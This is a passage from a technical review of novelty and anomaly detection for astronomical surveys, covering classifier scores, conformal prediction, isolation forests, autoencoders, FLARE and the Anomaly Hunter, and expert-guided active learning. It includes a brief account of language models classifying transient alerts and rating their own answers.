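To test novelty detection, Cui and colleagues used heartbeat stars, which were missing from the training data. These are pairs of stars in very elongated orbits whose brightness pulses briefly when the two pass close together. The table gives the AUROC of three scores for the power-spectrum network trained on the seven classes of variable star. In some versions the team used VOS, which creates artificial outliers during training, or DICE, which removes the connections that contribute least to the output.

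| Score | Ordinary network | With DICE | With VOS | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| ODIN | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Energy | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.84 |

Energy was the best of the three scores with the ordinary network but close to random guessing after training with VOS. A score that works well with one version of a network may therefore fail with another. The highest value, 0.85, is also somewhat too high as an estimate of performance, because the team picked it from 16 combinations of score and network tested on the same heartbeat stars. Even with that combination, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the heartbeat stars also flagged 54% of the known variables. With the ordinary network, each of the three scores flagged at least 94% of the known variables at the same detection rate.

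Higher accuracy did not make novelty easier to detect. The combined system classified variable stars slightly better than the power-spectrum network alone, but its best AUROC for heartbeat stars was just above 0.5. Cui and colleagues could not use VOS or DICE with the combined system, so its result should be compared with the first column of the table, where the AUROC was about 0.7.

### A training loss designed for unfamiliar galaxies

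Prakash and colleagues changed the training itself in their August 2026 study of galaxy images. They used a loss called IsoMaxPlus, which replaces each logit with a distance. The network converts an image into a list of numbers and learns a typical list, or prototype, for each class. If d_k is the distance from the image to the prototype of its true class, the loss is

L = −ln [exp(−10 d_k) / Σ exp(−10 d_j)].

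The factor of 10 applies only during training. Suppose a galaxy is at a distance of 0.5 from one prototype and 1.5 from two others. During training, the nearest class has a probability of 99.99%, so the loss is already small. When the classifier is in use, the same distances give a probability of 58%. Training can therefore separate the classes well without producing near-certain probabilities in use.

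The probabilities still depend only on the differences between distances. A galaxy at distances of 5.5, 6.5 and 6.5 also has a 58% probability of belonging to the nearest class, although it is far from all three prototypes. The team therefore used the distance to the nearest prototype, which is 0.5 for the earlier galaxy and 5.5 for this one, as a second novelty score alongside entropy.

The images came from DECaLS, a survey with a 4-metre telescope in Chile, and Galaxy Zoo volunteers had classified them by shape. The researchers trained the same 34-layer network on about 18,000 images from nine classes, using the ordinary loss, IsoMaxPlus, or IsoMaxPlus with MC dropout. For MC dropout, they used 50 predictions per image. The unfamiliar galaxies in the test were 5,756 mergers, 4,098 irregular galaxies, 3,828 galaxies with round bulges and 1,324 in a second merger class.

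| | Ordinary loss | IsoMaxPlus | IsoMaxPlus with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the nine classes | 97.5% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Macro F₁ | 0.944 | 0.961 | 0.959 |
| Calibration error | 0.0095 | 0.0026 | 0.0033 |

The differences in accuracy and F₁ were not statistically significant over six runs. Calibration error, the average gap between the classifier's confidence and the share of its labels that are correct, was already below one percentage point with the ordinary loss. Yet the entropy of that network's output separated familiar and unfamiliar galaxies poorly, so good calibration on known classes is little evidence that a classifier will be unsure about objects from an unknown class.

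The entropy and distance distributions of familiar and unfamiliar galaxies overlapped less with IsoMaxPlus than with the ordinary loss. Prakash and colleagues report that, at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar galaxies, the share of unfamiliar ones rejected rose by nearly 90%. They don't give the rates themselves, so the increase could be from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%. The threshold also allows a 5% false-alarm rate, five times FLARE's usual target.

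The selection of images probably made the task easier than it would be in a survey. For most classes, the team kept only galaxies on which a large majority of volunteers agreed, and galaxies with mixed features might cause many more false alarms. The team also chose each image's scale partly based on the galaxy's class, so the network could have used the scale as a clue. Astronomers couldn't set the scale this way for a galaxy they hadn't yet classified.

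### Prediction sets

A method called conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of possible classes. FLARE applies it to each class separately:

1. Astronomers set aside labelled objects that the classifier was not trained on, called calibration objects.
2. For each class c, they run the calibration objects of that class through the classifier and record 1 − p_c, which is high when the classifier gives the true class a low probability.
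3. For a new object, they compute the same quantity and count the calibration objects of class c that score at least as high. If there are m of these among n, the p-value of the class is (m + 1) / (n + 1).
4. The prediction set contains every class whose p-value is above a chosen limit α, which is 0.10 for a 90% set.

A set can leave out the most probable class and keep a less probable one. Suppose a classifier gives a new object a 60% probability of being a cataclysmic variable and a 15% probability of being a superluminous supernova. If only 4 of 99 calibration cataclysmic variables received a probability of 60% or less for their own class, that class has a p-value of 0.05 and the set excludes it. If 30 of 99 calibration superluminous supernovae received 15% or less for theirs, that class has a p-value of 0.31 and the set includes it.

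The method guarantees a minimum coverage, which is how often the set contains the true class. If a new cataclysmic variable comes from the same population as the 99 calibration ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Only ten of those places exclude the true class from the set, so the set contains it at least 90% of the time. Coverage differs from purity, which also depends on how common each class is.

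Calibrating each class separately protects the rare ones. The four smallest classes make up only 7% of FLARE's training sample, so a method could satisfy a 90% guarantee on overall coverage while missing every member of those classes.

Calibrating each class separately requires enough objects in each. With eight, the lowest possible p-value is 1/9, or 0.11, so a 90% set could never exclude the class. A 90% set needs at least nine objects and a 99% set needs 99, but FLARE has only 68 tidal disruption events. A simple split would have left seven of these for calibration, so Sasli and colleagues rotated objects between training and calibration. Rotation removes the strict coverage guarantee, and they instead report measured coverage, which was 90.2% overall and ranged from 86.8% for tidal disruption events to 96.8% for superluminous supernovae. About 79% of objects received a single label.

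Coverage can drop even for a trained class if the data change. The 95% sets from the 17-class version of Deep-LC contained the right class for 95.3% of test objects, with an average of 1.8 classes per set. Cui and colleagues then tested the system on 100 Delta Scuti stars, which are small pulsating stars, using light curves from the ASAS-SN survey. Deep-LC had been trained on this class but not on data from this survey. Coverage fell to 79%, even though the average set grew to four classes. The single most probable label was right for only 37% of these stars, and the larger sets were at least some warning that it was unreliable.

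The method gives no guarantee for an untrained class. A nova doesn't come from the same population as any of FLARE's calibration objects, so the argument about ranks does not apply, and no set can contain the label "nova". The set may be empty, or it may contain one wrong class or several.

An empty prediction set can signal a novel object, but known objects can produce one too. A 90% set omits the true class for up to a tenth of known objects, and if such an object fits no other class, its set is empty. Sasli and colleagues found that set size was a weak novelty score. They also tried two related measures, the width of a range of calibrated probabilities and a set based on how densely each class fills the feature space. These had AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.59, respectively, on the 53 transients from classes not used in training, but at a target false-alarm rate of 1%, neither flagged any of the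 16 that were not novae.

### FLARE's report on AT 2018cow

The fast blue transient AT 2018cow shows how a prediction set can expose a doubtful label. FLARE's top label, based on 15 detections over 58 days, was "cataclysmic variable", but the 90% prediction set excluded that class.

The report also gives the object's credibility, the largest p-value of any class, which is low when the object fits no class well. AT 2018cow's credibility was about a quarter of the median for cataclysmic variables. FLARE's novelty alarm, which combines 14 scores, gave a p-value of 0.009, just below the 1% limit, and the system sent the object to an expert for review.

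For the nova that FLARE labelled a Type Ia supernova, the reported set also excluded that class, and the credibility was 0.14, compared with a median of 0.50 for Type Ia supernovae.

In regular use, FLARE posts a classification only if the 90% set contains a single class or if every class in the set is a kind of supernova, in which case it posts "supernova". When Sasli and colleagues replayed the first three detections of the gamma-ray burst ZTF26abzxgsr, the set contained both "core-collapse supernova" and "cataclysmic variable", so the system would have posted nothing. This rule lets astronomers avoid publishing a doubtful label even when they do not know whether the object is new.

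These individual cases don't show how often a set excludes the most probable class for ordinary objects, and the team had already chosen AT 2018cow as an example of novelty. Sasli and colleagues plan to look for such contradictions among the 7,631 objects in the Bright Transient Survey that have no spectroscopic type. Spectra of those objects would show how many are really unusual.

### Language models that rate their own answers

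Some recent classifiers are multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text and can explain their labels in words. *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models* tested whether Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could sort detections into real and bogus, given written instructions and 15 labelled examples from each of three surveys. The model's average accuracy was 93%. It then rated the coherence of its own explanations from 0 to 5, and low ratings were more common for wrong labels.

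For the MeerLICHT survey, the team added some of the low-rated cases to the examples and ran the model again, which raised accuracy from 93.4% to 96.7%. About six months after the first tests, an updated version of the model reached 96.2% without the extra cases. The team considered it impractical to run a large model on every alert from Rubin, because each query takes several seconds and the queries could cost thousands of dollars a night.

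A harder test with more classes gave less encouraging ratings. *AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 configurations of language models on 1,500 ZTF alerts, divided equally among artefacts, asteroids, supernovae, active galactic nuclei and variable stars. Each model received three small images and 19 measurements from an object's first alert. It had to choose a class and rate its own evidence, main interpretation and discussion of alternatives from 0 to 5.

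In 11 of the 13 configurations, the model's average self-rating was at least 4 for more than 90% of the alerts. Average self-ratings were a poor guide to which model was most accurate. Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning had the best accuracy, at only 60.6%, but the lowest average self-rating, 3.99. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average self-rating, 4.89, and an accuracy of 41.9%. The task is difficult with a single alert and no light curve, and a group of human experts got only about 31% of a smaller sample right.

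Neither test can show whether the ratings detect unknown kinds of object. In the three-survey test, "real" would be the correct label for a new kind of explosion, so a high rating would be justified. All the alerts that Chen and colleagues used belonged to one of the five listed classes. A language model could in principle describe an unlisted possibility in its explanation, but testing this would require real objects from classes outside the list.

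### Novel objects that get a confident label

If a novel object has logits of 9, 4 and 3, like star A, it has the same maximum probability, entropy, energy and conformal p-values as a real Cepheid with the same logits. No threshold on these scores can flag the novel object without also flagging the Cepheid. Repeated predictions can help only if they disagree, but they may all place the object well inside the Cepheid region.

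In FLARE's tests with classes hidden from training, the energy score found 61% of the tidal disruption events and 12% of the novae, with false-alarm rates close to 1%. In a separate test that used only light-curve features, it found just 2% of the hidden cataclysmic variables, because the classifier confidently assigned them to other classes. The alarm that combines 14 scores found 29% of these variables, mainly through scores that measure how common an object's combination of features is in the training data.

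## Detecting novelty by distance, density and reconstruction error

A classifier can confidently label an object even though no training object has the same combination of features, as happened with FLARE's hidden cataclysmic variables. Detectors that work directly from the features, images or light curve can catch such an object by measuring how far it lies from the training data. Rare objects of known kinds and badly measured ordinary ones also lie far from most of the data, so these detectors flag them too.

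### Isolation forests

An isolation forest separates objects with random cuts. Each of its trees takes a random sample of objects, picks a feature at random and cuts the sample in two at a random value of that feature. It then cuts each part in the same way until every object is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. An unusual object tends to be alone after only a few cuts. Its score is

s = 2^(−E[h] / c(n)),

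where E[h] is the average number of cuts needed to isolate it and n is the number of objects in each tree's sample. The term

c(n) = 2 (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) − 2(n − 1)/n

is the typical number of cuts for a sample of that size. An object that needs the typical number scores 0.5, and one that is alone almost at once scores close to 1.

Suppose four stars have periods of 1, 2, 3 and 10 days, and period is the only feature. Seven of the nine days between the shortest and longest periods lie between 3 and 10, so the first cut isolates the 10-day star 78% of the time. Averaging over all possible cuts, with c(4) = 2.17, gives these scores:

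| Period | Average number of cuts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.28 | 0.48 |
| 2 days | 2.88 | 0.40 |
| 3 days | 2.50 | 0.45 |
| 10 days | 1.24 | 0.67 |

The method is fast and needs no labels, but irrelevant features weaken it. A common setting uses 256 objects per tree and stops after eight cuts, each on a randomly chosen feature. If an object is unusual in only one of 160 features, the eight cuts include that feature only about 5% of the time.

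A high anomaly score also shows only that an object is rare. *A Convolutional Autoencoder-Based Pipeline for Anomaly Detection and Classification of Periodic Variables* (Chan, Cheung and colleagues, 2021) applied an isolation forest of 100,000 trees to about 730,000 periodic variables from ZTF. The 100 highest-scoring stars were mostly cool, luminous giants with large, irregular variations, concentrated in the disc of the Milky Way. Such giants are a known kind of star, and dust probably accounts for part of their red colour. Spectra might still show that some of them are peculiar, which the ranking alone could not establish.

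### Distance and local density

A simpler score is the distance from an object to its nearest neighbours in the training data. A single distance threshold does not suit every class, because examples of common classes lie closer together in feature space than examples of rare ones. The local outlier factor therefore compares the density around an object with the density around its neighbours. An object two units from its nearest neighbours is unusual if those neighbours are 0.2 units apart, but ordinary if they are also two units apart.

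The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how features vary together:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the object's list of features, μ is the average list for a class, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the spread of each feature and the correlations between them. Cepheids with longer periods tend to be more luminous. Suppose the correlation between period and luminosity is 0.9, and each is measured in standard deviations from its average. A star two standard deviations above average in both has D = 2.1. A star two above in period and two below in luminosity has D = 8.9, although both stars are the same ordinary distance from the average. Neither of the second star's values is remarkable on its own, so an isolation forest would probably need more cuts to isolate it than it should for such an unusual combination.

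The covariance matrix is hard to estimate for small classes. With 160 features it contains 12,880 separate numbers, and FLARE's 68 tidal disruption events are too few to determine them all, so a detector has to share one matrix between classes or simplify it. The Mahalanobis distance suits a class that forms a single oval cloud, but if a class has two separate clumps, its average can fall in the empty space between them, and an object there would look typical of the class.

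Adding features can also hide a real difference. If 160 features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, two ordinary objects are about 17.9 apart, give or take 1. Shifting one object by five standard deviations in a single feature raises the typical distance to only 18.6, which is within the normal scatter. With two features, the same shift would raise it from about 2 to 5.4. Real features are correlated, so the effect is smaller in practice.

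### Distances inside a trained network

A classifier's internal layers provide a shorter list of features that the network has already learned to use. *A Classifier-Based Approach to Multi-Class Anomaly Detection Applied to Astronomical Time-Series* (2024) removes the last layer of a trained light-curve classifier, so the network outputs 100 numbers for each object instead of a label. It then trains a separate isolation forest of 200 trees on each of 12 common classes and uses the lowest of the 12 anomaly scores, so an object gets a high score only if it is anomalous for every class.

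Training a separate forest for each class protects rare classes. Tidal disruption events make up 0.6% of FLARE's training set, so a tree that sampled 256 of its objects would contain fewer than two of them on average. The tree would isolate them quickly, making even an ordinary tidal disruption event look novel. In a forest trained only on tidal disruption events, an ordinary one would be among many similar objects. The drawback is that a novel object could be missed if it resembles any of the 12 classes. A related paper, *A Classifier-Based Approach to Multi-Class Anomaly Detection for Astronomical Transients* (2024), claims an improvement only for certain types of transient.

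*Multi-Class Deep SVDD* (2023) trains a network to gather each known class around its own centre. An object's distance to the nearest centre is its novelty score.

Both methods depend on which details the network keeps. Training favors details that separate the known classes, and the network can discard the rest. If a new kind of explosion differs from Type II supernovae only in a detail that didn't help distinguish Type II from Type Ia, the network may place it among the Type II supernovae, where its distance score would be normal.

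### Similarity in a random forest

Random forests can measure similarity without labels. A program makes artificial objects by drawing each feature separately from the values in the real data, which keeps each value realistic but removes the relationships between features. It trains a random forest to distinguish real objects from artificial ones, so the trees must learn which combinations of values occur in the real data. For each pair of real objects, the program counts how often both end up in the same leaf, the last group a tree sorts an object into. A pair that shares a leaf in 30 of 100 trees has a similarity of 0.3 and a distance of 0.7. Objects with a large average distance to all the others are outliers.

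Baron and Poznanski (2016), in *The weirdest SDSS galaxies*, applied such a method to more than two million spectra from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey and examined the 400 galaxies with the highest scores. They found galaxies with extreme emission-line ratios, very strong absorption lines or unusual gas motions, as well as close pairs of galaxies and galaxies that contained a supernova. The list also included gravitational lenses and heavily reddened galaxies, which are known objects whose light was altered on its way to us. Earlier searches, each designed for one kind of oddity, had reported only a fraction of the 400. The method can therefore find many kinds of unusual object at once, but someone still has to work out what each one is.

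Two million objects form about two trillion pairs, so comparing every pair takes a lot of computation. As in ordinary classification, the trees also don't measure how far a value lies beyond their last threshold, so an extreme object can share a box with much more typical ones.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the input from that list. Training on ordinary objects reduces the difference between the input and its reconstruction. The network should reconstruct an unfamiliar object poorly if doing so accurately requires information the list cannot hold, and the size of the error is used as the novelty score.

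Reconstruction error can be low for a novel object and high for an ordinary one. Suppose every training object has two features, the second always twice the first, and the first ranges from 1 to 3. An autoencoder that stores one number can keep the first feature and double it to recover the second. It would perfectly rebuild an object with the values 100 and 200, although these are far from the values of any training object. It would have a larger error on an ordinary object whose second feature is 4.5 instead of 4 because of noise. Real networks extrapolate less exactly, but they can rebuild an unfamiliar object if it follows the same patterns as familiar ones. They cannot compress random noise, because it has no pattern, so noise raises the error even for ordinary objects.

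Tsang and Schultz (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Classifier for Variable Stars with Novelty Detection Capability*, avoided relying on the error alone. Their autoencoder compressed 200 measurements of a star to 16 numbers, and its training gave noisier measurements less weight. They added two measures of the rebuilding error, together with the star's period, average brightness and spread in brightness. A second network sorted the stars into eight classes and described each class as a Gaussian cloud in this feature space. The novelty score was

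E(z) = −ln Σ φ_k N_k(z),

where φ_k is the share of stars in class k and N_k(z) is the density of its cloud at the star's position z. Stars in sparsely filled regions score high. The researchers also call this score an energy, but it measures the density of training objects, whereas the energy score computed from logits does not.

They trained the system on light curves from ASAS-SN and tested it on stars that ASAS-SN lists as "VAR", meaning variable but of no specified type. With a threshold that 5% of the training data exceeded, it found 82% of the VAR light curves, and 89% of its flags were correct. When they added an absolute magnitude, a colour and a magnitude largely unaffected by dust, like the W used for Gaia's Cepheids, it found 96% of the VAR light curves, and 90% of its flags were correct.

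These are among the best figures for any novelty detector, but the test was favourable. More than a third of the test light curves were VAR. If only one in a thousand were novel, purity at the same threshold would be about 2%. Tsang and Schultz had also removed light curves with poor periodic fits from the known classes but not from the VAR group, so the detector may partly have been picking out irregular or poor data. Some of the improvement from the catalogue data could also be spurious. Tsang and Schultz replaced missing magnitudes and colours with a placeholder number, which gave the affected stars unusually high scores. If VAR stars lacked these values more often than others, the detector would have flagged them because the values were missing.

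### The Anomaly Hunter for Alerts

*Anomaly Hunter for Alerts (AHA)* (Iskandarli, Lintott and colleagues, 2026) applies autoencoders to live alerts. The system uses three autoencoders trained on ZTF objects from the broker Lasair. The starting sample contained about 5,300 objects with spectroscopic types: 3,923 Type Ia supernovae, 929 Type II, 262 stripped-envelope supernovae and 186 "exotic" objects, such as active galactic nuclei, tidal disruption events and superluminous supernovae. Only the three ordinary supernova types counted as normal, so the system searches for anything that does not look like a common supernova, including objects from known classes.

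Each autoencoder used a different kind of data, and quality cuts left a different subset of the sample for each.

| Data | Numbers before and after compression | Exotic test objects among the ten highest scores | Flagged in 25 days | Given top priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the light curve and host galaxy | 22 → 8 | 1 of 43 | 206 | 16 |
| New, template and difference images | 12,288 → 8,192 | 1 of 10 | 127 | 15 |
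| Light curve in two filters | 352 → 8 | 1 of 12 | 359 | 60 |

The test gives little evidence that objects with high scores are more likely to be exotic. The image test set had roughly 280 objects and the light-curve test set roughly 300, so ten objects chosen at random from either would include at least one exotic object about a third of the time.

Iskandarli and colleagues also looked for supernovae with odd properties among each autoencoder's ten highest scores. Counting these, they judged 70% of the top ten to be real anomalies for the feature autoencoder, 40% for the image autoencoder and 60% for the light-curve autoencoder. Many had a missing or wrong host galaxy in the catalogue, which is a data error. One of the anomalies, SN 2020nps, is officially labelled a Type IIn supernova, but its light curve has been rising for years, and it lies almost exactly at the centre of a galaxy with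 a known active nucleus. It is probably the nucleus flickering rather than a supernova.

Noise caused many of the other high scores. The feature autoencoder gave its highest scores to objects whose latest rate of brightening or fading was poorly measured. The image autoencoder tended to give high scores to noisy images and to those with faint or invisible host galaxies. Its compressed version keeps two thirds as many numbers as the original images, which is enough to reconstruct most real structure, so much of the remaining error may be noise.

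The team ran the system on the live stream from 1 to 25 December 2025. Sherlock, Lasair's catalogue-matching program, had already labelled many of the flagged objects as active galactic nuclei or cataclysmic variables. The team inspected the flagged objects that were labelled supernovae or had no host or no clear label, and gave 87 top priority. The autoencoders flagged the candidates, and the team chose the 87 mainly because their light curves had evolved over several years without looking like a supernova's. At least three official names appear twice in the lists under different ZTF identifiers, so the number of distinct sources may be slightly lower.

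Iskandarli and colleagues recommend taking spectra of all 87 but report none, so nobody has shown that any of them is new. Catalogues already suggest an identity for many. Of the 60 from the light-curve autoencoder, at least 14 match known or suspected cataclysmic variables, two match classical novae and two match eclipsing binaries. Finding such objects is still useful because it reveals wrong supernova labels. A few others may be superluminous supernovae, according to the ALeRCE broker's classifier.

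The light-curve autoencoder had a reported purity of 97% on the live stream, but any flagged object that Sherlock did not classify as a supernova counted as a success. Such objects made up 220 of the 361 flags in the paper's final count. They are anomalies by the team's definition, but a catalogue search had already identified most of them.

### Features or raw measurements

Researchers disagree about whether to give a detector raw measurements or features that astronomers have chosen. Chosen features are compact and often have a physical meaning, but they can leave out the property that makes a new object different. Raw measurements preserve more information, but also the noise, and a network needs many examples to learn which parts matter.

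Sasli and colleagues compared light-curve features with raw detections for classification. They retrained a transformer, a network that reads the individual detections, on the same objects as FLARE's trees. It reached a macro F₁ of 0.64, against 0.72 for the trees with light-curve features, and the trees did better in all five repetitions. Averaging the trees' predictions with those of a network that used both kinds of input raised the score from 0.71 to 0.76, because the raw data contained information that the features lacked. This improvement disappeared once the classifier had data on host galaxies.

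The methods that supposedly use raw data also rely on chosen features. Tsang and Schultz folded each light curve on a period from a catalogue before giving it to the network. Chan and colleagues rescaled and folded their light curves, which removed the period and average colour. They then added these two features back as inputs to the isolation forest because they expected them to help.

For novelty detection, the choice of data representation seems to affect which objects a system finds more than how many. The three autoencoders in the Anomaly Hunter flagged only one object in common, an active galactic nucleus. Combining their inputs in a single model would have meant discarding about half of the nightly alerts, because many lacked one of the three kinds of data. When Sasli and colleagues tried five ways of representing the data for blind detection, the best versions performed about equally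 well. Their training set was small, at about 10,500 objects, which favours hand-chosen features. They acknowledge that networks trained first on far larger unlabelled samples might do better.

### Fourteen scores on the same objects

FLARE compares most of these methods on the same real transients. Four of its 14 scores use the classifier's output (maximum probability, entropy, energy and ODIN). The others include Mahalanobis distances, nearest neighbours, an isolation forest, the local outlier factor, a Gaussian mixture and the reconstruction error from a linear compression method.

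With only light-curve features and a false-alarm rate of 1%, energy was the only single score with a usable detection rate on the 53 transients from families outside the taxonomy. Outlier detectors like those in earlier ZTF searches, such as isolation forests, found one or two. These methods can rank novel objects fairly high on average and still miss most of them at this false-alarm rate, because a few known objects with extreme features or unusual sampling rank highest.

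Averaging the scores did not solve the problem. Suppose the energy score ranks an object above 99.9% of known objects, but the other 13 scores rank it near 50%. Its average rank is 54%, far below that of a known object that all 14 scores rank at 90%. Averaging helps when several scores each rank an object as moderately strange, as they did for the hidden cataclysmic variables.

Adding data on host galaxies helped more than changing the score, raising blind detection of the classical novae from one to seven of the 37 (3% to 19%). With those data, a nova stood out because it had no host and its light curve did not fit cataclysmic variables, the only common class without hosts. But in a larger test that included hidden tidal disruption events, adding a search for a faint source at the same position before the outburst improved classification but lowered detection from 40% to 35%.

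The results below use the average of all 14 scores with host-galaxy data. The last column gives the number of detections expected if the detector flagged the 16 objects other than novae only as often as known objects.

| Target false-alarm rate | Actual rate | Novae found, of 37 | Others found, of 16 | Others expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 7 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 6.5% | 21 | 3 | 1.0 |
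| 10% | 13% | 30 | 5 | 2.1 |

Even for the novae, the detection rate at the 1% setting is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 9% to 34%.

### Missing information or too few objects

Sasli and colleagues suggest that measurements in two filters may lack the information needed to recognise the other families. Astronomers define most of these families by their spectra, and the light curves of luminous red novae overlap those of faint red supernovae. Changing the scores, their combinations and the representation of the data made little difference, which is consistent with a limit in the data itself. Removing 114 peculiar supernovae from the training set did not help either, so the detector was not missing the other families because it had learned from these supernovae to accept strange objects.

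Results from regular use support the same conclusion. On the denser data from Fritz, a detector set to produce about one false alarm a week flagged 27 of 78 objects outside the taxonomy. Nearly all of the 27 were novae, and two were fast blue transients like AT 2018cow, whose rapid evolution is visible in a light curve. The detector flagged none from the families that astronomers define by their spectra.

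But the sample is too small to show that light curves and host galaxies lack the information needed to detect these objects. One detection among 16 objects is compatible with a true detection rate from under 1% to about 30%. The 16 also belong to five families, which may not be equally hard to detect. At its loosest setting, the alarm flagged five of the 16 objects, and chance would produce that many only about 5% of the time. Light curves and host galaxies therefore probably contain some information about these objects, but too little for the present scores to find many of them at a 1% false-alarm rate.

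The missing-information explanation seems more likely for the families defined by spectra, especially since FLARE could not reliably separate stripped-envelope supernovae from other types even with labelled examples, but it remains unproven, as Sasli and colleagues acknowledge. Testing 100 such objects would help, because a detection rate of 6% would then have an uncertainty range of about 2% to 13%. A low rate could still result from the scores rather than from missing information. Training a classifier on dozens of labelled members of one family would be a more direct test. If it still confused new members with ordinary supernovae, a blind detector using the same measurements would have little chance of finding them.

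## Human review and learning from the first confirmed examples

A blind detector ranks objects, and astronomers then decide which of the top-ranked ones are worth taking a spectrum of. In active learning, the program uses their judgments to re-rank the remaining objects. The first confirmed members of a new family can also help a classifier recognise the others.

### Why an outlier may be of no interest

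An isolation forest or an autoencoder can rank objects by how unusual their data are, but whether an object is interesting depends on what the astronomer is studying. A dwarf nova is useful to someone who studies cataclysmic variables but a nuisance to someone looking for supernovae. *Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks* (Sreejith and Nichol, 2026) reports that the top of such a ranking usually mixes unusual stars and galaxies with artefacts and other statistical outliers.

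SNAD, a team that develops anomaly searches for astronomy, distinguishes outliers from anomalies. The team's overview, *SNAD* (2026), explains that an outlier is unusual in the data, while what counts as an anomaly depends on the expert and the task. SNAD has even deliberately searched for artefacts to build the collection described in *Dataset of artefacts for machine learning applications in astronomy* (2025).

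An anomaly in this sense does not have to be a new kind of object. Most of the finds below belong to classes astronomers already knew, although earlier catalogues had missed or mislabelled the objects.

### How programs use an expert's answers

SNAD's program PineForest begins with an ordinary isolation forest and shows the expert the highest-ranked object. The expert examines it and answers "anomaly" or "regular". The program then gives every tree in the forest a score, using a formula from *Coniferest* (2024):

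s = Σ y_j d_j

Here d_j is the number of cuts the tree makes before it isolates object j. The label y_j is −1 for an anomaly, +1 for a regular object and 0 for an object without an answer.

Suppose an expert has marked one dwarf nova as an anomaly and two eclipsing binaries as regular. One tree isolates the dwarf nova after 2 cuts and the binaries after 7 and 8, so it scores −2 + 7 + 8 = 13. Another tree needs 6 cuts for the dwarf nova and only 3 and 4 for the binaries, so it scores −6 + 3 + 4 = 1. PineForest replaces the lowest-scoring trees with new random ones, ranks all the objects again and shows the expert the next candidate. The surviving trees tend to isolate the kind of object the expert wants.

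The formula also shows why the first anomalies matter so much. After 49 "regular" answers and one "anomaly", the sum depends mostly on how the trees treat the 49, so the program has learned mostly what to ignore. An expert who already has examples of the target can supply them at the start. In the first experiments reported in *Supernova scores for active anomaly detection* (2026), as few as ten examples made the search considerably faster.

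Astronomaly, which Lochner and Bassett (2022), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Anomaly Detection with Astronomaly*, designed for almost any type of astronomical data, keeps the search for outliers separate from the user's preferences:

1. An isolation forest, or another outlier detector, ranks the objects by their features.
2. The user looks at a small number of them and scores each from 0 (uninteresting) to 5.
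3. A random forest learns to predict these scores from the features and estimates a score for every other object.
4. The program adjusts each estimate according to how close the object lies to those the user has scored, so that it keeps exploring regions where the user has seen little.
5. The user scores objects from the new ranking, and the program repeats the last two steps.

A later version, Protege, drops the outlier detector and predicts the user's scores with a Gaussian process, which also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Protege shows the user objects with high predicted scores and objects whose predictions are very uncertain.

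Sreejith and Nichol gave the three programs the same features and counted how many targets each found in its first 100 objects. In one test, the targets were variable stars among 430,431 ZTF light curves from a single field. In the other, they were merging or disturbed galaxies in images from the European satellite Euclid.

| Program | Variable stars in the first 100 | Disturbed galaxies in the first 100 |
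|---|---|---|
| Astronomaly | 38 | 29 |
| Protege | 83 | 19 |
| PineForest | 78 | 70 |

Protege was the best program on the light curves and the worst on the images, so results on one kind of data do not reliably predict results on another. Because the targets were familiar kinds of object, the test measures how quickly a program learns what its user wants, not whether it can find something the user did not know to ask for.

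Sreejith and Nichol then combined Protege and PineForest to search 10,000 Euclid images and found 799 galaxies or other objects with unusual shapes. These included 202 ring galaxies and 29 gravitational lenses or lens candidates, nine of which were missing from the published Euclid lens catalogues they checked.

### What reviewers have found in real surveys

At a workshop in 2025, the SNAD team ran PineForest on ZTF light curves from four patches of sky that Rubin's commissioning camera had also photographed. *What ZTF Saw Where Rubin Looked* (Pruzhinskaya, Lavrukhina and colleagues, 2025) describes two sessions of 50 inspections for each patch, for a total of 400, or about 1% of the 42,433 objects.

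The inspections revealed six variable stars that no catalogue had listed. Two show activity like the Sun's, two are probably close binaries with spots, one is probably a single spotted star, and one may be a star stretched by a companion's gravity. The other inspected objects included known variable stars, about a dozen candidate young stars, active galactic nuclei, a possible supernova and three known asteroids. All four patches also contained artefacts, but the team does not report how many.

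The team also corrected the period or class of six known variables. Gaia's catalogue listed one eclipsing binary with a period of 0.549 days, about half the true value of 1.102 days. The same kind of error can make a contact binary look like a Cepheid. Another star was labelled a semiregular variable, a class of red giants, but it is blue and may be a dwarf nova or a hot star with irregular eruptions.

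In *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts*, O'Ryan and Gómez (2025) ran a much larger search on images from the Hubble Space Telescope. They used AnomalyMatch, a program that learns from the images themselves instead of from features. To find more edge-on protoplanetary discs, the dusty discs around young stars, they began with three pictures of such discs and a set of ordinary images.

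AnomalyMatch also learns from unlabelled images. If it assigns a class a high probability for a slightly altered copy of an image, training pushes it to assign the same class to a heavily altered copy. The program then shows the user the images with the highest anomaly scores and uses the user's labels in the next round of training.

Because the discs had odd shapes, the program also picked out other oddly shaped objects, and O'Ryan and Gómez added these to the training set as they appeared. The set eventually contained 1,025 ordinary images and 375 anomalies, including 178 merging galaxies and 63 gravitational lenses. The trained program took two to three days to process the whole archive. O'Ryan and Gómez inspected the 5,000 highest-scoring images and reported 1,176 new anomalies in 19 classes, or roughly one for every four images. The proportion of unusual images was probably higher, because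 the 1,176 exclude objects already in the literature and a large galaxy can appear in up to five cutouts.

The biggest group was 417 merging or interacting galaxies. The paper's abstract gives 86 new lens candidates, but its list of contributions gives 138. The researchers called an object new if they found no publication about it. They classified these objects by shape alone, so some pairs of galaxies could be chance alignments, and the lenses are still candidates.

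The search found no protoplanetary discs that were missing from the literature. O'Ryan and Gómez explain that the known discs had become a small part of the training set, and that the archive contains few observations of such discs through the filter they used. Mergers were the most common anomaly in both the training set and the results. Their being much more common in the sky than protoplanetary discs may partly explain this, but a program that learns from its user's choices also tends to return more objects like the ones already chosen.

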